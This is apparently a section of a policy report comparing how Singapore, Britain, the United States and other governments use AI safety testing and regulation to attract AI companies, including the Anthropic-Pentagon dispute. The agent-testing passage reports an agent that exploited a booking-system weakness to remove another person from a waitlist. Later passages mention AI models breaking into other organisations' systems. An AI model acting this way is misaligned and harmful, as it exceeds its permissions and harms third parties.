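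It is too early to say that the testing has increased adoption. According to the strategy, the share of small and medium-sized firms in Singapore that used AI rose from 4.2 to 14.5 per cent between 2023 and 2024, before the pilot began. AI Verify was already available then, but the government was also helping firms to buy digital tools.

The sandbox gives companies little reason to move to Singapore. About half of the 33 organisations in the pilot were based outside the country, in places such as Canada, Germany and Taiwan, and received the same help. IMDA has also proposed an international standard for testing generative AI. EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* explains that the standard would make test results easier to reproduce and compare. Testers in London who used the same methods would benefit as much as testers in Singapore.

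Testing firms have a stronger reason to come to Singapore. The criteria in AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* include "a commitment of business activity in Singapore", along with technical competence and sound finances. Accreditation is free, lasts 12 months and includes introductions to customers. On 14 October 2026, IMDA announced the first five accredited firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. All five are also listed as testers in the 2025 pilot, so the foundation already knew the firms accredited so far.

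### Rules for AI agents

AI agents carry out tasks with little supervision, so a mistake can do more damage than a wrong answer from a chatbot. In January 2026 Singapore published a governance framework for them, which the government describes as the first of its kind from any state. The voluntary framework advises companies to limit what an agent can do, decide which actions need a person's approval, test and monitor the agent, and explain its abilities to users.

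In October IMDA added a guide to testing agents, which it had discussed with more than 20 companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) describes four steps: identify the risks, design tests, analyse the results and the agent's logs, then keep monitoring and retesting.

The logs matter because an agent can complete its task in an unacceptable way. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) describes an agent in Australia that, while booking a gym class, found a weakness in the booking system and removed someone else from the waiting list. A test that checked only whether the customer got a place might have counted this as a success. The guide therefore tells testers to check which tools the agent used, what information it opened and whether it stayed within its permissions.

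Chee describes the guide as one of several tools intended to build Singapore's reputation as a testbed for AI safety. IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, said it was meant to help organisations adopt AI with more confidence.

### Why Singapore prefers guidance to a general law

Singapore has no general AI law, though the government is assessing whether it needs one. In its strategy, the government says it has found it useful to test its assumptions first through voluntary frameworks, training and sector-specific guidance, but that it "will not hesitate to regulate or legislate where necessary and effective". Sector regulators also issue their own guidance. The financial regulator consulted on AI risk guidelines in 2025, and the health authorities updated theirs in 2026.

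Voluntary tests commit companies to very little. Organisations in the pilot chose which risks to test, and they did not have to fix the problems testers found or withdraw applications that did badly. A company with a dangerous product can choose not to take part. Like most assurance in Britain, the sandbox covers applications but not the general-purpose models they are built on, although Singapore's safety institute does test models.

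The government answers that it is learning before it legislates, which is sensible for a technology that changes this quickly. But IMDA and the foundation did not ask for access to the pilot's results. They learned how testers design a test and which parts are difficult, but not how many applications failed or whether their owners fixed them. A government would need that information to judge whether voluntary testing is enough. Banks and hospitals might not have taken part without confidentiality, but IMDA could have asked for anonymous totals.

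Ministers became less confident in voluntary measures in autumn 2026, after several developers disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. In September Teo said AI might eventually need a safety regime like civil aviation's (Lee, 2026, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*). Two weeks later she called AI companies' existing safeguards insufficient, since malicious users can turn to openly available models (CNA, 2026, *Existing safeguards by AI companies insufficient as models grow more capable*). By 6 October the government was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses (CNA, 2026, *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses*).

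If binding rules follow, Singapore will find out whether companies valued its safety work or mainly the fact that it was optional.

### Safety research and the Singapore Consensus

Singapore has committed more than S$1 billion to public AI research and talent from 2025 to 2030. Responsible AI is one of several priorities, along with AI that uses fewer resources and AI for robots. The government's strategy has no separate figure for safety, so spending on it can't be compared with the budget of Britain's institute.

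Singapore has had more visible success in bringing researchers together. In April 2025 it hosted more than 100 AI safety experts from 11 countries, who produced the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities. The document sorts technical research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and keeping control of systems after deployment. It does not bind governments or companies. At a second meeting in May 2026, a similar number of people from 12 countries looked for new priorities, including the safety of agents. The meeting's supporters included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and Concordia AI, a safety organisation that works in China.

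Few places can bring American and Chinese researchers together as easily as Singapore, but the meetings may well be worth more to safety than to the country's economy, since most participants go home afterwards. A separate scheme for visiting professors had nine international researchers in May 2026, but it covers all kinds of AI research, and the example in the government's strategy is a project on predicting hip fractures.

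### Which companies came, and why

More than 70 companies have set up what the government calls AI centres of excellence in Singapore since late 2023. Many of the centres belong to firms that were already there, such as the ride-hailing company Grab. The strategy also lists several AI companies and laboratories that have set up bases there, and two large investments in computing.

| Company | What it has brought or promised |
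|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | A research laboratory, which works with local institutes on Southeast Asian languages |
| Microsoft | A research laboratory; S$7.0 billion for cloud computing and AI infrastructure by 2029 |
| Amazon Web Services | S$23.5 billion for its Singapore operations and cloud infrastructure by 2028 |
| AMI Labs, Sierra and Cognition | Bases for these newer AI companies |

The two investments total S$30.5 billion, about 30 times the minimum the government has committed to public AI research. The strategy presents them as a sign of confidence in Singapore as an AI hub, but does not show how much of the money the companies had spent or planned before 2025. Cloud infrastructure also serves many customers outside AI.

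OpenAI and Nvidia also expanded in Singapore. OpenAI, which has its Asia-Pacific base there, committed more than S$300 million to applied AI in the country, The Edge Singapore reported. Nvidia announced a research laboratory for embodied AI, meaning AI in robots and other machines, according to *Singapore updates national AI strategy with sector missions and stronger governance*.

EDB reports that OpenAI chose Singapore for its business environment, large number of users and strong technology culture. In EDB's *For AI-driven businesses, Singapore is a launchpad for growth in Southeast Asia*, an EDB vice-president said so many AI firms were opening offices because they wanted customers, important hires and a "trusted business ecosystem". Safety might be part of that ecosystem, or of OpenAI's "business environment", but neither answer mentions testing. The omission is significant because EDB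 advertises accredited testers to investors and would presumably have repeated any company's praise for them.

Talent and access to markets do more than voluntary testing to attract companies to Singapore. Yi Tay, a Singaporean who leads one of Google DeepMind's teams in the city, works on Gemini, the company's main model. Singapore also gives companies a base from which to sell to the rest of Southeast Asia. *Singapore to advance AI agenda as Asean chair* (Goh, 2026) reports that the country will chair ASEAN, the region's association of states, in 2027 and plans to align members' approaches to AI governance and ease the flow of data between them. If neighbouring countries began to accept Singapore's test results, its safety policy would also help companies sell in those countries. They would probably accept Singapore's results for companies based elsewhere too.

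The influence of tax is harder to assess. Singapore's standard rate on company profits is a low 17 per cent, and the government can offer lower rates to investors it wants to attract. Companies rarely say in public that they came for the tax rate, so its absence from their stated reasons is only weak evidence that it didn't matter.

Singapore's offer to robot makers is the part that most clearly ties safety to a place. The government is turning Punggol, a district in the north-east, into a testbed where robots can operate in real surroundings under special permits. Robot makers have to bring their machines and some engineers to Singapore, whereas a software company can have its chatbot tested from abroad.

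Singapore is short of land and electricity for data centres, and it rations new ones through competitive applications. In November 2026 the United States added restrictions and licensing requirements on sales of advanced chips to Singapore. Teo promised that legitimate businesses would keep their access, according to CNA's *Singapore to safeguard access to critical AI infrastructure* (2026), but the US government decides whether to grant the licences.

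## Governments that advertise light rules instead

Other governments, led by the United States since January 2025, offer AI companies few rules and quick access to electricity, chips and planning permission. The best argument for this approach is that it saves time. Frontier developers release new models every few months, so a company could lose its lead during a compulsory three-month review, even if the review itself was cheap. Data centres lose money while they wait for power because their chips quickly become outdated. Researchers want to work where the biggest computers are, so places that attract investment also attract talent.

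Hawkins argues in *The five things governments must get right to attract AI investment* that companies choose places where infrastructure is available and affordable, rather than where "AI policy sounds strongest". A delay of 12 to 18 months can make the original investment plan obsolete. Ireland's government and grid operator in effect paused new connections in some areas around Dublin, and projects that already had land and money waited years for power. Hawkins runs a company that sells computing power, so he has a commercial interest in the argument, but Singapore's shortage of land and electricity has limited its data centres in much the same way.

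A hypothetical company buys £1 billion of chips that last five years, then waits 15 months for a grid connection. It loses a quarter of the chips' useful life, or £250 million if they lose value at a steady rate. If safety testing and documentation cost £10 million a year, the company spends £50 million on them over the five years. A prompt connection would therefore save it five times as much as an exemption from the safety work. Moving the data centre abroad would not avoid that work if the rules cover any model sold in the country.

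A country can therefore connect data centres quickly and still regulate AI strictly. Hawkins recommends Romania for its cheap power, although Romania is in the EU and has to apply the AI Act.

### The summits drop the word "safety"

| Summit | Official name |
|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit |
| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit |
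| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit |

The summits' names slightly exaggerate the shift away from safety. The Seoul summit dropped safety from its title, but 16 companies still promised there to publish safety frameworks. The bigger shift came at the Paris summit, where the American vice-president, JD Vance, dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" and said restrictions on AI would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations". Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, quotes both remarks and describes a general retreat from AI safety that year. Britain renamed its safety institute days after the Paris summit.

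President Emmanuel Macron used the Paris summit to announce about €109 billion of private investment in France, mostly for data centres, and to advertise the country's nuclear electricity. These were only pledges, but they are some evidence against the claim that investors avoid strict rules, because the AI Act applies in France.

India's summit emphasised development and wider access to AI. Its technology minister reported more than $250 billion in infrastructure pledges. Shortly before the summit, India had offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 on services they sell abroad from Indian data centres. The tax holiday may have mattered more to investors than any AI policy.

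The G7, a group of large democracies, made the same shift in June 2025. At a meeting in Alberta, Canada, its leaders issued a statement on AI and prosperity that, Kraus notes, does not contain the word "safety". The main risks they raised were strain on power grids and some people missing out on the technology. Two years earlier, in its code of conduct, the G7 had advised developers to test their models for biological threats.

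American pressure explains some of this. President Trump threatened tariffs against foreign digital rules that harmed American companies, so a government might soften its AI policy to avoid a trade dispute rather than to attract anyone. But France changed its position before Trump returned to office. In 2022 it proposed extending the AI Act to general-purpose models, and in late 2023 it joined Germany and Italy in opposing such rules. Between those dates, the French start-up Mistral raised €105 million. Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder and former minister, warned that high compliance costs "could kill Mistral". France now had a developer of its own to protect, which is a different motive from attracting foreign ones.

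### Japan's AI Promotion Act

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and it took full effect that September. The government wanted to make Japan the world's most "AI-friendly" country. The Act sets up a strategy headquarters under the prime minister and asks companies to cooperate with government policy. The government can investigate harmful uses and offer guidance, but the Act contains no fines.

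Much of the foreign money came before the Act. Between January and April 2024, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle announced plans to invest about $26 billion in Japanese cloud computing and data centres. The Act can't have caused those decisions, but the companies may have liked Japan's existing policy and expected it to continue. Japan already relied on voluntary guidelines, and its copyright law had allowed developers to train AI on protected works since 2019. Japan also kept the safety institute it had founded in 2024, so it did not give up testing to attract AI companies.

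### The AI Action Plan and the Tech Prosperity Deal

The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. According to Kraus, a section titled "Remove Red Tape and Onerous Regulation" called AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". Trump also signed an order to speed up environmental permits for data centres. The plan still provided for testing frontier models for national security risks. The American safety institute, which the administration had renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), would do much of this work. It would also take on the new task of guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad.

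In September 2025, Britain and the United States signed the Tech Prosperity Deal, a non-binding memorandum of understanding on AI, quantum computing and nuclear power, during Trump's state visit. The British government announced £31 billion of investment by American technology companies alongside it, including £22 billion from Microsoft and £5 billion from Google.

About half of Microsoft's money was for running its British operations, and the rest was for new capital spending. Google opened a data centre in Hertfordshire that week, but had started building it the year before. In December the American government suspended the deal over trade disputes, such as those about Britain's digital services tax and food standards.

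Britain offered both light rules and safety expertise, so the deal does not show which attracted the companies. The memorandum even provided for cooperation between Britain's safety institute and CAISI.

### What Google asks of governments

Google's *AI Pioneers* (2025), the brief behind the OECD article described earlier, advises governments on how to attract AI investment. Besides skills and infrastructure, it recommends choosing cloud services by default, letting developers train models on copyrighted material, and checking what existing rules cost. It praises the American, British, Singaporean and Japanese approaches to AI risk. It criticises the EU for "broadly regulating AI at the model level" and mentions companies that delayed products there because the rules were uncertain.

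Google has a large stake in this advice. It sells cloud services, trains its models on other people's writing, and has to follow the EU's rules for general-purpose models. It also planned to spend about $75 billion on capital investment in 2025, so governments have good reason to listen to it.

Google does not ask for an end to safety policy in the brief. It approves of Singapore's AI Verify and the G7 code of conduct, both voluntary, and lists public confidence in AI among the goals of good policy. Its examples of how countries have attracted data centres include tax exemptions in Mexico, a large investment fund in Saudi Arabia and faster planning approval in Australia. None of the examples shows investment following the removal of a safety rule.

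### Whether deregulation produces a lasting lead

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri disputes the case for light rules. Abiri criticizes the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country should postpone safety rules until it has won the race for AI. This belief makes sense only if deregulation produces a lasting lead, safety rules slow developers down enough to matter, and reaching the frontier first makes a country safer on balance.

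Abiri disputes the first premise, arguing that other countries catch up within months. On a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. The United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity, but its lead shrank because training became cheaper, developers published many of their models, and researchers took what they knew to new jobs.

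The gap was still small at the end of 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best Chinese model available for download was about three months behind the best closed models, measured by public release dates. China also caught up under binding rules. Since 2023 it has required security assessments before companies can offer many generative AI services to the public, and Baidu held back its chatbot for about six months to complete one. Much of the assessment concerns political content, which makes it an imperfect comparison with safety testing, but it did delay releases.

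Abiri's argument is about national security and is less convincing when applied to investment. A government that wants jobs and tax revenue does not need a permanent lead over China. A company that is three months ahead with each new model can earn a great deal before its rivals match it, and the country where it is based will share in the proceeds.

### Whether safety rules drive capital away

For the second premise, Abiri relies mostly on evidence from other industries. American drug reviews took a median of 26.6 months before a reform in 1992 and about 9.9 months in the most recent period. The reform set deadlines for decisions and let the regulator charge companies fees, which paid for more reviewers. In Britain, financial start-ups that entered a regulatory sandbox raised 15 per cent more money. A review of 58 studies found that environmental rules tended to encourage innovation.

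The drug example is the most useful for AI because it suggests that a safety review can be much faster if the regulator has enough staff and a timetable. The sandbox is less relevant, since it helps firms through existing rules without adding new ones. Abiri also claims that investment flows towards regulated markets, but one of the surveys used to support this claim asked investors about digital assets, not AI.

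That claim is too strong, because American-led deals fell after the EU began to enforce its privacy law. Abiri accepts that bad rules do harm, citing the Dodd-Frank Act, an American law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, which raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and was hardest on small banks. The evidence better supports the view that some rules drive capital away, and that how much they drive away depends heavily on their design.

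### Whether being first makes a country safer

In response to the third premise, Abiri argues that a race without safeguards endangers the country that wins it. Cyberattacks and mass disinformation come first, then easier access to biological weapons, and eventually systems that nobody can control. A country's own models could cause any of these, and rivals would soon have similar models.

Events in 2026 supported Abiri on cyberattacks. In April, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. Over the following months, developers disclosed break-ins by AI models, including four at Anthropic, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The Trump administration had come to office opposed to AI oversight but now wanted to see the most capable models before release.

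### How far the United States had moved by late 2026

On 5 May 2026 the US government announced voluntary agreements that gave CAISI access to several developers' unreleased models, according to EY. Trump planned to sign a broader order on 21 May but cancelled because he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China, Fortune (2026) reported. The draft asked companies for access to their models 90 days before release. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had opposed it, while OpenAI supported it. Companies reportedly feared delays to their products and restrictions on sharing models with allied countries that did their own safety tests.

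Trump signed a weaker version on 2 June. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico's description of the shorter review as a victory for the industry. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), credits America's lead to talent and to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". It then sets out the review in three steps:

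1. Officials develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. Developers may give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, and Anthropic withdrew both from public use. They returned on 1 July (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). Two weeks after the ban, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and received approval for a general release in July.

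Two think tanks that usually disagree about regulation both describe the Trump administration's system for reviewing AI models as a form of licensing. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, says the system is "voluntary" in name only. The free-market Cato Institute (2026) called it "a licensing system in disguise". Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser quoted by PYMNTS, described the approvals as "almost vibes-based" and blamed the administration for not hiring experts in advance. The government finished the framework for these reviews in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

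A secret framework is a poor way to advertise light rules, because companies can plan around a published 30-day review but not an unexpected export ban. The June ban also affected foreign customers, so countries that relied on American models had reason to worry about their access. It remains unclear whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with other governments, which matters to Britain's institute after the interruption in September.

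RANE (2026), a risk-analysis company, warned that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. There was little sign of investors leaving. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), by late September OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and Anthropic was preparing to go public at a possible valuation of more than $2 trillion. Both might have raised money on better terms without the new controls, but investors who want a share in a leading frontier developer have few options outside the United States.

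On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed a voluntary accord on frontier models. Companies that follow it would monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls, hire an independent evaluator, and put a board committee in charge of the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". Sitting beside Trump at the White House signing, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "safety is how trust is earned", Basu reported. This is the adoption argument that Britain and Singapore use.

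### The state laws

American states also set AI policy. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted for a ten-year ban on most state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. Three large states have nevertheless passed laws on frontier AI, described in The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

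| State | Takes effect | Main duties of large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| California | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 |

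OpenAI and Anthropic still had their headquarters in San Francisco almost a year after California's law took effect. This counts against the idea that any safety law drives developers away, but it is an easy test because the duties are light for companies of that size, most of which already had safety frameworks. New York's law also covers models that developers offer in the state, so a company can't escape it by moving to Texas. The Illinois audits will cost more and will be a better test of what companies are willing to accept.

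The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) predicts more investigations of AI companies. It advises them to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to keep those commitments consistent with what they tell Congress and state attorneys general.

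## Anthropic, OpenAI and the competition to host them in London

Companies can also have a reputation for safety, and a government may hope to benefit from hosting such a company. Britain had an opportunity to do this in 2026, when the US government punished Anthropic for refusing to drop two limits on military use of its Claude models. British officials drew up proposals to expand the company's presence in London. OpenAI, which had accepted the Pentagon's terms, was expanding in the city at the same time, so the two companies make a useful comparison.

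### What a safety reputation brings a company

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic's *Partnerships* page describes it as "an AI safety and research company". Researchers who worry about AI may prefer to work for a company that shares their concern, and cautious banks may prefer to buy from one. Investors may care about safety only because it helps the company hire and sell.

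The hiring figures are consistent with this. The venture-capital firm SignalFire reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept 80 per cent of its recruits for two years, compared with 67 per cent at OpenAI. Engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. But safety may not be the reason, because Anthropic's value was rising fast and its staff also had a financial reason to stay.

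It is unclear how many of Anthropic's London staff work on safety. TahawulTech's *Anthropic AI plans UK expansion* counts about 60 safety researchers among more than 200 employees in April 2026, but IT Channel Oxygen's *All aboard Claude* (2026) describes the same 60 only as AI researchers.

### The Pentagon dispute

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a $200 million contract and accepted the company's restrictions on how the department could use Claude. Rosen's *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* describes how this changed in January 2026, when a Pentagon strategy memorandum required contracts to permit "any lawful use". The department also accepted in the memorandum that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

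Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still banned using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Most of the dates below come from a court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses" |
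| 26 February | Anthropic refused |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally found that Claude was a supply-chain risk |
| 6 March | The Pentagon ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days |
| 25 September | An appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case |

The Pentagon had previously reserved this kind of label for companies linked to foreign adversaries, such as China's Huawei. Rosen argues that the Pentagon could have ended the contract or invited other bids instead. Meanwhile, it was completing a deal with OpenAI, which accepted all lawful uses but negotiated safeguards, reportedly including restrictions on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI's contract is secret, so outsiders can't tell how much these safeguards differ in practice from the limits Anthropic wanted.

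Anthropic went to two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The Washington appeals court upheld the other designation, finding "ample support" for it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Anthropic requested a rehearing, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*).

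That ruling still stood on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The lost contract was small for a company valued at $380 billion that spring. Hegseth's other threat was far more serious. He appeared to say that no Pentagon supplier could have "any commercial relations" with Anthropic, which depends on Amazon for cloud storage and Nvidia for chips. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) calls this a potential death sentence for the company. The order that followed was narrower, covering the Pentagon's own systems, including contractors' work on them.

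Anthropic also gained from the dispute. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, won praise for standing on principle, and downloads of Claude rose. OpenAI faced a backlash, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that his deal looked "opportunistic and sloppy". Koopman (2026) reported in *Anthropic reveals $80bn loss as AI giant files for blockbuster IPO* that by October Anthropic was filing for a stock-market listing that could value it at up to $2 trillion. Most of the rise in its value probably reflects demand for its models, so it shows only that the refusal did not ruin the company.

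In CSET's terms, the refusal was a costly signal, because Anthropic lost business to keep a promise it could have dropped. But Rosen points out that neither Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon nor OpenAI's prohibits mass surveillance of foreigners, so the limit on surveillance would not protect anyone in Britain. The refusal also created a risk for the British armed forces. Anthropic's models reach the Ministry of Defence mainly through the American software company Palantir, and nobody has settled who would pay if Washington told its allies to remove the models from shared systems.

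Anthropic kept working with the rest of the US government. In October 2026 it committed $150 million over three years to a federal science programme and announced a 40 per cent discount for government partners.

### The September resignations

The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent, though he judged current models to be low-risk.

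OpenAI lost David Robinson, who had led the writing of its safety reports and called its culture "broken". On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, who advised Britain's taskforce in 2023, published an essay urging people who put safety first to leave the frontier developers.

Resignations matter more for Anthropic than for most companies, because its reputation is supposed to appeal to exactly these researchers. A few departures are little evidence of how many people are leaving, but being more careful than OpenAI is a weaker selling point once some of these researchers argue that no frontier developer is responsible enough. Anthropic's reputation can still attract people who care about safety among other things. John Jumper, the Nobel laureate, had joined the company from Google only two months earlier, though his reasons may have had nothing to do with safety.

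That month, Amodei called for companies to "pace the frontier", and Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. It chose the consultancy Accenture as a partner and said both firms expected to invest at least $1 billion in such evaluation over five years, much more than the Pentagon contract was worth. The investment may create work for the assurance industry that Britain hopes to build, although Accenture can carry out the evaluations wherever Anthropic has staff.

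### Britain's offer to Anthropic

Britain already had a memorandum of understanding with the company from February 2025, and it later made agreements with OpenAI and Google DeepMind too.

The Pentagon dispute gave British politicians a reason to seek a larger Anthropic presence. About a week after President Trump attacked Anthropic in public, Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London, wrote to Amodei inviting the company to expand in the city and promising a "stable, proportionate and pro-innovation environment". Governments use such language to advertise light regulation, which is odd in a letter to a company in trouble for its safety limits, but stability was probably what Anthropic most lacked in the United States.

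In April the Financial Times reported that officials at DSIT, the technology ministry, had drafted proposals for Anthropic. These ranged from a larger London office to a dual listing, with the company's shares trading in both London and the United States. City AM's *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash* says Downing Street supported the work, and quotes a person familiar with the proposals who called the dual listing "the dream". Officials planned to present the proposals to Amodei when he visited in late May.

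Anthropic announced a larger London office on 16 April, more than a month before the planned visit. The new building, near Regent's Park, has room for 800 people, about four times the company's London staff. In *Anthropic Announces Major UK Expansion*, Quinn took the lease as a sign that Labour's efforts were working. That is doubtful, because Anthropic had probably begun looking before the ministry's proposals were ready. Companies usually need months to find and negotiate an office of that size. Khan's letter and the dispute could still have sped up the decision.

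The dual listing does not seem to have come about. Anthropic held its early talks with Wall Street banks, and after filing for a listing in October it told bankers it planned to raise $69.3 billion. Koopman (2026) reported in *Anthropic retracts $69bn IPO plans after sending inaccurate figures to banks* that the company withdrew the pricing details in November because some figures were inaccurate. A London listing would have helped the stock exchange, which has struggled to attract large technology companies, but it would not have brought many researchers.

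### The reasons the companies gave

OpenAI announced in February 2026 that London would become its largest research hub outside San Francisco. It employed about 30 researchers there at the time and did not say how much it would spend. According to Tech.eu's *OpenAI to establish London as biggest research hub outside the US*, the company cited Britain's "world-class talent", leading universities and culture of collaboration between disciplines.

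Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, said OpenAI's decision confirmed Britain as "the place to pursue AI innovation that is both safe and transformative". OpenAI's own reasons did not include British safety policy or the safety institute. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, did call Britain an ideal place for research to make AI safe, but he attributed this to the talent and the universities. The London team will work on alignment and evaluation, so the country may well gain safety researchers, though they would be coming for the same reasons as other researchers.

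Anthropic's explanation came closer to the official account. Pip White, who runs its business in northern Europe, said Britain had "institutions that understand what's at stake with AI safety" as well as ambitious companies and "an exceptional pool of AI talent". White's statement is some of the best direct evidence that a state's safety expertise can attract a developer. None of the companies that expanded in Singapore gave a similar reason. Britain's safety institute was testing Anthropic's Mythos model that same week, so White was describing a real benefit.

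White's job is a reason to treat her remark with caution, however. When she joined, Anthropic's *New offices in Paris and Munich expand European presence* described her as responsible for sales across Britain, Ireland, the Nordic countries and several others. She was addressing customers and a host government that had been courting the company. Anthropic also attributed the new office to demand from European businesses. It was opening offices in Paris and Munich, where the AI Act applies, and it has signed an agreement with Australia's government too.

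Shehadi's *Anthropic expands in London as it looks beyond Pentagon dispute* quotes Rowan Wilkinson of the think tank Chatham House, who thought the dispute might have accelerated the expansion and that the lease could be a signal to Washington. But she thought Anthropic would probably have expanded within a few years anyway, because of British tax rates and the supply of talent. Tax is the weaker of these two reasons, since Ireland's standard rate on company profits is much lower.

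OpenAI's behaviour supports Wilkinson's view. It had no dispute with the Pentagon to escape, yet it announced its first permanent London office in the same week that Anthropic announced its expansion, with 544 places for a staff of about 200. RTÉ's *OpenAI to open first permanent London office in 2027* lists the jobs there as research, engineering, customer support, policy and sales. The coding company Cursor also planned a London headquarters, and the data company Databricks quadrupled its space. Anthropic's expansion was larger than OpenAI's, so the dispute or the safety institute may have made some difference, but companies without either motive were also choosing London.

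### How much office space AI companies took

Property market data are the best measure of how quickly AI companies expanded in London, although the estimates disagree. The Next Web's *US AI giants are colonising London, and squeezing its startups* has figures going back to 2024. Three property firms have published counts for the first half of 2026: CBRE in *Central London Office Take-Up Rises in Q2 as AI Occupiers Drive Demand* (2026), Knight Frank in data reported by IREI's *AI firms lease more London office space in six months* (2026), and JLL in research described by Business Quarter's *AI companies drive London office demand* (2026).

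| Source of the count | 2024 (sq ft) | 2025 (sq ft) | 2026 (sq ft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Next Web | 130,000 | 211,000 | 565,000 by the end of April |
| CBRE | Not given | 317,979 | 705,371 by the end of June |
| Knight Frank | Not given | 500,000 | 661,068 by the end of June |
| JLL | Not given | Less than half its 2026 figure | More than 700,000 by the end of June |

The totals for 2025 range from 211,000 to 500,000 square feet, probably because there is no agreed definition of an AI company. All four sources show that AI companies leased more in part of 2026 than in all of 2025, with increases ranging from about a third to well over double.

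Business Quarter reports that AI companies took as much as a third of the office space let in central London between April and June, a widely repeated figure that looks wrong. CBRE counted 2.7 million square feet of lettings in those months. A third of that would be 900,000 square feet, more than any property firm recorded for AI companies in the entire half-year. On CBRE's numbers, the share was about 17 per cent.

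A few leases account for much of the growth. Anthropic took 158,500 square feet and OpenAI 95,500, together 36 per cent of CBRE's total for the half-year. The two offices will hold 1,344 people. The companies employed about 400 in London when they signed, leaving room for about 940 more. By comparison, Google DeepMind already employs about 2,000 people in Britain. Most of the new jobs may not be in research, since only about 90 of the 400 or so existing employees were researchers.

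### Data centres and rising costs

London attracted the companies' offices, but much of their spending on computing went elsewhere. Days before announcing its new office, OpenAI paused its main data-centre project in Britain, blaming energy costs and regulation. The regulatory complaint was apparently about copyright rather than safety. In August Anthropic agreed to spend $45 billion over six years with Nscale, a British computing company. *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the computers will be in West Virginia and that Nscale planned to list its shares in New York.

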